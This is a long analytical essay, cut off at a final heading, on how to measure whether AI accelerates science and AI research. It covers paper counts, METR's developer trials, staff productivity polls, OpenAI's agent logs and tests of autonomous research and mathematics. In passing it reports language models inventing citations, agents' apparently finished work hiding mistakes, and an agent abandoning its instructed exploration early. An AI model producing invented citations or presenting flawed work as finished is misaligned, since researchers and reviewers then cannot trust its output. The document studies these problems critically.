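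Papers might instead have come to contain more results. Brand counted figures, tables, theorems and lemmas as a proxy, and found that none had become more common per paper. The share of papers that link to computer code had risen, but no faster after ChatGPT appeared. He admits that these counts are crude, since one result can fill three figures, but a large rise in results per paper would probably have shown up in them.

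Brand had started from work by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who found no explosion of economics papers on the main preprint sites. The number of new economics papers on arXiv grew by 14% a year between 2022 and 2024 and by 19% a year between 2024 and 2026. In machine learning, where a jump seemed most likely, the rate was 18% in both periods. Growth in SSRN's economics and finance collections rose from about 5% a year to 10%, but the data there are sparse. Even these modest rates may overstate growth, because authors can update an arXiv paper at any time, and counting papers by the date of their last update makes recent years look busier than they were.

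Bekkerman and colleagues find somewhat more change. The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics. They attribute a 2023 jump in health and life sciences to recovery from a slow 2022, after the disruption of the pandemic. On most of their other measures, from variety of vocabulary to team size, the old trends continued.

So AI may have raised the number of papers a little, but by much less than the threefold gap between Hao's two groups. Many researchers still don't use the newest tools, and others may not spend the time they save on writing more papers. The gains may also be in quality, or in private laboratories that publish little, and paper counts would miss both.

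### The production-progress paradox

Kapoor and Narayanan call the gap between the growth in papers and the pace of progress the "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. Their evidence includes Bloom and colleagues' findings on research productivity and a survey in which scientists judged Nobel-winning work from the 1980s to be about as important as that from the 1910s, although far more people and money now go into research. The prizes now also reward older work. Around 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 were less than twenty years old, compared with 50% in 2015.

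Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that each of these measures has weaknesses. An ageing list of prizewinners, for example, might only reflect slower recognition. But it is hard to believe that progress has risen close to 500-fold, so the gap seems real.

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for the gap between the growth in papers and the pace of progress is more speculative. A scientist can follow only so many papers a year, and as the number grows, people fall back on well-known work and new ideas get lost. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects over risky ones. If this explanation is right, a tool that makes papers easier to produce could slow science down. They compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. But the same gap would appear if ideas were getting harder to find and the extra papers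 did no harm. Kapoor and Narayanan think rising difficulty can explain only part of the slowdown, and how large a part is unclear from the evidence.

One reply to the argument that human attention limits scientific progress is that AI's output now includes results anyone can check. Lean can check that a proof is correct without human attention, so in principle a thousand such proofs could arrive at once and none would be lost in a queue for review.

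Checking that a result is correct doesn't show whether it is worth having. Google DeepMind ran its mathematics system Aletheia on 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *What DeepMind's Aletheia Experiment Shows and Our Experience Creating Takase.com* (2026), the system's own checker passed 212 answers, of which experts could grade 200. The experts found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on an unintended reading that made the problem empty. Requiring a Lean proof would remove the flawed answers but not those 50, because a computer can only check the statement it is given. Newer systems may well do better than this November 2025 model, but someone still has to state the question correctly.

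In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Collas (2026) rejects counting results altogether, because he sees human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as having always been a by-product. This may be right for pure mathematics, but it is too strict for medicine, where a drug that works helps patients even if nobody understands why.

AlphaFold is a better test, because experiments can check its predictions and biologists have had several years to use them. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second, so having many checkable results changed what researchers study. It also drew them towards neglected proteins, the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues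 found. But the relative rise could reflect researchers moving between proteins rather than an increase in total research. Hill and Stein have so far found no sign that early drug development is shifting towards the newly predicted proteins.

The reply therefore weakens the paradox but doesn't remove it. A larger output does mean more progress when a machine or an experiment can check the result and someone already wanted the answer, but most papers meet neither condition.

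### Subtracting the errors

A wrong paper can be worse than no paper, because other people spend time reading it, building on it and refuting it. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier found that misuse of machine learning led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which produced a tool that doctors could use.

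AI could also reduce errors if authors used it to check their work before posting. To test whether they do, Brand had GPT-5.4 examine 4,800 proofs from arXiv papers. If authors had been running such checks, errors that a model can catch should have become rarer, but if anything they were slightly more common in 2025. Some were simple algebra mistakes. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, but these matter less for comparing error rates over time than for estimating the error rate itself.

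Some authors also cite papers that don't exist, because a language model made them up. The data on how often this happens are poor. The AI vendor K-Dense, in *Reproduction, Not Generation, Is AI's Killer App for Science*, mentions 50 invented citations in a sample of 300 peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, but a detector flagged them, and one conference isn't enough to estimate a rate for all of science. An invented citation does little damage by itself, but it suggests that nobody checked the rest of the text.

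Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers can no longer use polished language as a sign that an author has taken care, so they have to look harder at more papers.

A field can publish more papers and still produce less of value if its error rate rises. Suppose it publishes 1,000 papers a year, 20% of them are wrong, and each wrong paper wastes other researchers' work worth half as much as a sound paper. The net output is 800 − 100 = 700. If AI raises the number of papers by 36%, to 1,360, and the share of wrong ones rises to 35%, the net output is 884 − 238 = 646, which is 8% lower than before. With 1,360 papers, the break-even error rate is about 32%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well enough to say which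 side of break-even any field is on.

### A rule for choosing

Anyone testing whether AI is speeding up a field should choose the measure before looking at the data, because the choice can change the result. In Brand's work, output among authors who were already on arXiv before 2020 has clearly risen if each author gets full credit for every paper, but it is roughly flat if co-authors share the credit, because teams have grown. Believers and sceptics could each pick the measure that supports their view. Trying many measures creates a similar problem. With ten unrelated measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to show a change. Researchers should also set the earlier trend they will compare against in advance, or a recovery from a bad year will look like an effect of AI.

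The measure should be an outcome that AI cannot easily inflate. A good test is how hard it would be to double the number without discovering anything. Doubling the number of papers now costs only a modest amount in computing. Citations would take more effort to double, and solving a problem from an old list would require an answer that satisfies whoever posed it. Wheat yield in independent field trials can't be doubled without better wheat or better farming.

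Finally, the report should include at least one input and one outcome. According to Blekhman, Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure measures effort, the time people would have needed to find the same protein structures, so it should be reported with what biologists did with them. An outcome alone can hide a fall in research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort. Suppose a crop's yield has been growing by 1% a year, and after breeders adopt AI it grows by 2% while their research effort, human and AI together, triples. Progress has doubled, but research productivity has fallen by a third.

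## How to measure how much faster AI makes researchers

Crop yields and other outcomes respond slowly to better research, so people who want an early sign of a speed-up study researchers at work. Measuring a speed-up means comparing a working day with AI to the same day without it, but only one of those days happens. Randomised trials instead compare similar tasks done with and without AI, while surveys rely on people to imagine the missing day. Usage logs give a detailed record of the day with AI but almost no information about the day without it. Trade-off questions provide an indirect estimate, based on what researchers would give up to keep their AI.

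Almost all of this evidence is about people who write software, many of them at AI companies. It applies fairly directly to AI research and much less to laboratory biology.

### Trials with software developers

In spring 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes, each developer chose jobs from their own to-do list and split them into tasks of an hour or two, 246 in all. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then allowed AI on randomly chosen tasks and banned it on the others. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had spent.

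The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them about 24% of their time, according to eWeek's *Surprise*, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. On a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have spent 119 minutes but believed they had spent 80.

Random assignment makes this result hard to dismiss, since nobody could choose to use AI on the easier tasks. But METR warned that the slowdown might not hold for later models. Experienced people working in code they know well may also have the least to gain from an assistant. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even then, the developers would have misjudged their own speed by more than 20 percentage points.

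METR (2026) repeated the experiment with the tools of late 2025. Developers who had taken part the first time now needed 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so taken at face value, the data are consistent with AI making no difference.

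METR does not take these results at face value, because many of the people and tasks with the most to gain had dropped out. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Developers who ran several agents at once could no longer give a reliable time for any single task. METR (2026) adds in its February progress report that some participants kept certain work out of the study, and it calls the method unreliable for current tools.

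A study can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Over all ten, AI would save 31%. If the developer keeps those three out of the study because doing them without AI would be tedious, the study measures a saving of 10%.

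So the true speed-up for the returning developers in late 2025 was probably larger than 1.2 times, but nobody can say by how much. The refusals show that developers had come to depend on AI, but not that it made them faster, since the developers of early 2025 also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Studies could avoid the problem of timing several agents at once by counting finished work, most obviously pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for review. But pull requests have the same weakness as papers. A developer with an agent can submit smaller ones, or ones that nobody would have bothered with before, and colleagues still have to review them all. Twice as many pull requests would mean a twofold speed-up only if the average one were worth as much as before.

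Even a large randomised trial is of no use if its data can't be trusted, as a case in materials science showed. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a company had given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in random order, and that they then discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper looked like the best evidence yet that AI speeds up physical science, and economists and journalists cited it widely. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

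The paper's design, as described, was better than that of most studies in this field, but its data came from an unnamed company and readers couldn't check it. Outsiders can't check the AI companies' polls and usage logs either. A single result therefore deserves less weight until someone else finds something similar with different data, though the lack of access is no reason to suspect fraud.

### What staff say about themselves

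In spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, made them roughly four times as productive. In an October poll, users of an unreleased model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

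These figures are probably too high, partly because people misjudge how much time they save. METR's first group of developers spent 119 minutes on work they thought had taken 80, so they overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overrate their speed by as much, their figure of four times should really be about 2.7. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's staff use much better tools on different work and may be better or worse judges of their own speed.

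An accurate measure of speed can still overstate how much more useful AI makes a researcher's work. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and distinguished speed (how much less time their tasks take) from value (how much more useful their work is to them, their team or their managers). Speed tends to be higher because people with AI take on extra tasks that it does quickly but that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Suppose a researcher with AI does in eight hours what would take 32 hours without it, making her four times as fast. If 20 of those 32 hours are for extra charts and small tools worth a quarter as much per hour as her main work, her output is worth 12 + 5 = 17 hours of main work, or about 2.1 times the value of eight hours without AI.

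The survey results fit this pattern. According to a summary by ClawdBytes (2026), the median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest numbers, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate. METR points out that a measure of speed can also understate AI's benefit, because it misses valuable work that people could not have attempted without AI.

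The way a company asks the question matters too. METR reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found it of little help in judging risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR thought even less of the October polls, which Anthropic ran informally on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA…* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

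Other estimates for Anthropic are much lower. METR found the company's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These estimates are for the whole company's progress, so they don't directly contradict a claim about how much one person gets done in a day. But if staff are 12 times as productive, something other than their working time must be limiting the company's progress.

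Better surveys could narrow this range. ClawdBytes reports that METR suggests asking managers or productivity specialists, because they see what a team delivers, not just how busy it feels. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses reported gains among AI engineers to estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, so any exaggeration in the surveys carries over into that estimate.

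### Usage logs

Records of what people and agents did don't depend on anyone's memory, and the simplest is the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this figure that if each line is as good and as compact as before, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output.

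A simplified version of the argument shows how much that condition matters. Suppose coding counts for 40% of a researcher's output and other work for 60%, and more of one partly makes up for less of the other. Under the usual formula, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or 2.3. If half the code is padding that nobody would have written by hand, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.7. Kwa stresses that the assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree. He mentions that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

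The fullest logs come from OpenAI, which has published two reports on its own research organisation. In the September 2026 report, OpenAI gives a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, or about 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person worked. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026). The October figure is per calendar day rather than per day worked, so it isn't directly comparable with August's. If researchers work five days out of seven, it comes to about 8 per working day.

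Agent-workdays measure input, so an agent that spends an afternoon on a wrong idea adds as much to the total as one that spends it finding a bug.

Spending has grown just as fast. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figures were $7,000, $11,000 and $23,000. These amounts mostly measure how much computing the agents use. They would be a better measure of how much researchers value the agents' work if researchers paid the bills themselves, but the company pays, and it doesn't pay list prices. A switch to a more expensive model would also raise the amounts.

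Some of OpenAI's numbers are easy to misread. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's "output" has risen 124-fold since December. In context, "output" seems to mean text that agents generated, and nobody at OpenAI claims that employees do 124 times as much research. Code per contributor has risen only several-fold from its level before 2025.

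The number of experiments per person seems to be a closer measure of research, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI also restricted work on its strongest model that month for safety reasons. After new security rules on 7 August, the computing power given to training experiments on models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week, and most of the freed computing power went to other models. The number of experiments can therefore reach a record even while work on the most important model declines.

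The most convincing evidence of help in the September report, though modest, is that researchers seem to ask their colleagues for help less often. Some OpenAI teams held regular sessions where researchers from other teams could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped its sessions, and posts in one of the main internal help channels declined. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Agents seem to have saved time for both the helpers and the people asking, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much.

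### Success on delegated tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier reads each session's record, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed. The September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly failures, the reported success rates are too high. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

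The November report measures how often AI succeeds at tasks without human help. OpenAI estimates that between March and October this rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

A rough calculation can convert an agent's success rate into a speed-up. In a made-up but plausible case, a researcher hands an agent a three-hour task, spends 45 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23%, the expected time is 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.06 hours, slightly more than doing it alone. At October's 46%, it is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.37 hours, a speed-up of about 1.3. The gain is larger if she can tell in advance which tasks will succeed, and smaller if checking takes longer. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks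 but stumble on core software engineering* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Success also varies widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without human help |
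|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models (inference) | 25% |

For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the average depends heavily on what researchers delegate. Suppose that in March they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and inference coding tasks. At the rates in the table, 52% of the tasks would succeed. If by October they had learned to give agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task, 68% would succeed, although the agents had not improved. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this, since a three-hour monitoring task and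 a three-hour coding task fall in the same group.

OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of its trend. They could also hide some of the improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder work. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. OpenAI could remove much of the problem by calculating a success rate for each kind of task every month and weighting those rates by March's mix of tasks. Giving each new model the same set of old tasks would be an even cleaner test.

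### Who had the ideas

None of these logs show whether agents contribute to the most important decisions. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a tiny part of it. For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, and Infobae describes their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the people who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

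This evidence is a handful of recollections, and people may be reluctant to credit a tool with their best idea. It is still a more direct measure of research progress than a count of code or dollars. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, and these interviews are a first, very rough attempt to estimate that share. The researchers interviewed also complained that agents lack taste in choosing what to study and produce "AI slop" that needs close review, though one had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas for long.

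OpenAI states that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures. Its logs also don't separate the effect of agents from that of more people. Documented work on safety and alignment, for instance, rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas.

### What researchers would give up

For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Respondents had to weigh AI against resources whose usefulness they know from experience, which a question about speed doesn't require.

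Each answer implies a multiplier. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as the full team without agents, and output is proportional to the number of people, then agents multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. In the same way, 70% of the computing power gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

These can't both be right, because each assumes that output depends on one input alone. A team that loses 40% of its people still has all its computers, so it probably loses less than 40% of its output. Suppose instead that output depends on both inputs and doubles when both double. The simplest such formula is output = people^a × computing^(1−a), where a is the weight on people. The two answers describe the same loss of output if 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), which makes a about 0.41. Output then falls by about 19% in either case, so agents multiply the team's output by about 1.2. Having agents is still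 worth as much as having 1.7 times the people, but output grows less than proportionally with the number of people.

All three figures rest on further assumptions and on answers about a hypothetical trade. The question concerned frontier agents, so some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of working without AI, which would make the multiplier too low. Dislike of losing colleagues would also lower it, as would having fewer people to direct the agents in a smaller team. But teams that have rebuilt their routines around agents would struggle for a while without them, and over just three months that would make agents look more valuable than they are.

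The answers nevertheless fit badly with a fourfold gain. If agents made a team four times as productive, and output were proportional to headcount, the team could lose 75% of its people and still produce as much as it did without agents. At 12 times, it could lose 92%. OpenAI's researchers use different models from Anthropic's and answered a different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. More likely, people who report being four times as productive are thinking of the tasks AI does well, while people who imagine losing colleagues are thinking of the whole job.

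### The mid-career engineer

A simpler trade-off is the choice between AI and a human assistant. In mid-2026 the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. By November OpenAI was asking researchers to compare its newest internal model with a stronger alternative, a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model.

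That comparison closely matches a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. In the 2025 version, a model reaches "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met this threshold. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) calls it the company's first public model to reach that level. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not meet the threshold.

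The survey supports the judgement but can't establish how much the model helps, because a preference shows only that researchers value the model more than the alternative, not by how much. The sample was also small, at 28 people, all of whom work for the company whose model was being tested. An engineer works one shift a day, while a researcher can run many copies of a model around the clock, so researchers could reasonably prefer the model even if each copy were much less useful per hour than the engineer.

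OpenAI also ran five tests, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists from the model's system card. In the two early-stage tests, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, and write small programs that speed up a calculation on an OpenAI chip. In the three later-stage tests, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models from competition data. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too limited by themselves but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. The tests measure what the model can do on set problems, so they don't show how much sooner a researcher finishes a project with its help.

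The framework's next level, "Critical", comes closer to measuring that. In the 2025 version, one way to reach it is for AI to produce a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. A company can check this against its own release history without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, although it would still have to show that AI, rather than more computing power, caused the speed-up.

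## How to test whether AI can do research without people

A company could reach that fivefold pace and still depend completely on its staff, as the ten-step project showed. Finding out whether AI can do research without people takes a separate test, which compares AI working alone with people working alone.

### The test that parity needs

The simplest test uses research questions that have no published answer. For each one, a group of AI agents works without people and a group of researchers works without modern AI, with the same deadline or budget. An editor puts all the papers into a common style, and experts grade them without knowing who wrote which. AI has reached parity if its papers are worth at least as much in total as the human ones.

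Comparing humans and AI on equal time can give a very different answer from comparing them on equal money. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running an AI agent. At those rates, $6,000 buys 40 hours of a person's work or 1,500 hours of an agent's. Equal budgets suit a funder who is deciding what to pay for. Equal deadlines are closer to Cotra's definition, which concerns how fast a field would move, but the AI side should then get as many agents as the field could run.

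The choice of questions can determine the result in advance. If they all come from finished papers, people have already answered every one, so AI can at best match them. On a list of famous open problems, AI can't do worse than people, because nobody has solved any of them. A fair sample would consist of questions that researchers are about to start on.

Each side also has to attempt about 90 questions to tell a 50% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence. At $3,000 a question, the agents would cost $270,000. If each question took one person three months, the human side would need more than 22 years of researchers' time. The expense and time required are probably one reason each existing study leaves out part of the test.

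### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether AI can do a whole research project without people. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so the answers were not online or in any model's training data. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well training can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data.

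An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for renting chips. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on tables 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues the team had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft.

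The agents failed at the parts of research where mistakes produce no error message. They started with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped them after testing them on small sets of invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist instead of revisiting any of them or starting again. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

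Both agents also had AI reviewers, whose main criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also managed their resources badly: both used less than half their model budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. And they lost track of their instructions: the personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

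A second run of the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, produced most of the same failures. Unlike the first agent, which underspent, this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

This is good evidence about how agents fail but weak evidence about how often. The judges knew AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Before the experiment, the surveyed colleagues put the chance of at least a "weak accept" at 30%. An agent with a 30% chance on each paper would fail on both 49% of the time, so two rejections are barely evidence against that estimate.

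No one graded the original human papers in the same way, so there are no human scores to compare with the AI's. Blind grading would help, but each paper would need several judges. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

More time would probably not have made these two papers good, because the agents left much of their budgets unused. The authors did find a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but training it on answers that only had the style of harmful ones did not. On a generous reading, that is some progress without people, which is all that adequacy requires. But an expert had to pick out the interesting result from a paper that was otherwise not worth reading.

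### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better in the study by Chen and colleagues, where people had defined success in advance. The task was to train small language models to avoid ten unwanted behaviors, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each habit, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

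share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each of three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model makes no progress on any one of them. A method that damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified whatever its score.

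Twenty-eight human researchers who had published on these problems each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten habits. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

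Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, because the researchers could not revise their submitted ideas after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods per habit and learned from each result. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the top method look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a typical random error of 5 points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per habit, would look about 5 points better. An error that size could not explain a 65-point gap, but the chance to revise might account for much of it. The study suggests dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

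Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study, gave people more time. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, and the score was the share of its potential that the strong model reached with this teacher. According to *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000.

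Another experiment in the study by Chen and colleagues comes closer to a test of supremacy, because it compares AI alone with AI plus a person. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's opening idea gave no measurable benefit on this kind of task. People had still chosen the habits, built the benchmarks and written the rules against cheating.

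Since Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, the difference in results must come mainly from the task and the set-up. Claude Opus 4.8 can beat experienced researchers at raising a given score, but it can't yet be relied on to decide which evidence would answer a question. How close AI research is to parity therefore depends on how much of it consists of raising scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind. Training a model to do better on a fixed set of coding problems clearly is, but deciding what the next model should be able to do is not.

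### Open problems in mathematics

Research is easier to judge in mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own current research for a challenge called First Proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model solved about five of them, and that a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. People had solved all ten before the challenge began, so the human score was certain to be ten out of ten. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least two had been open for years before people solved them.

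Aletheia's run on 700 Erdős problems had the opposite bias, since the website that lists them marked every one as open. Only 13 of 200 answers that its own checker had passed were useful, and the rest were wrong or beside the point. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) breaks down those 13. Aletheia found five of the solutions in the literature and produced three more itself that turned out to exist already. The other five seemed new, but three of them solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the five would have made a research paper.

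The number of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched older publications, and Liu's more recent count is four. This search took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs, and a proof checker can't help with it. Aletheia was therefore far from working alone. People had to sort through 200 answers to get five new results, or 40 answers per new result.

By September 2026, AI models had begun to solve harder problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website, had chosen as important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 and 72 hours, and must write its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

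Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved one problem on all six attempts and another on all four, while all 172 attempts at the unsolved problems failed. More attempts of the same kind would therefore probably have solved few additional problems.

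The requirement to use Lean may hide some of Astra's ability, because an AI could find a major proof and still score zero if it can't write the proof in Lean. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written version could cite.

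By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the current version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### What mathematicians have checked

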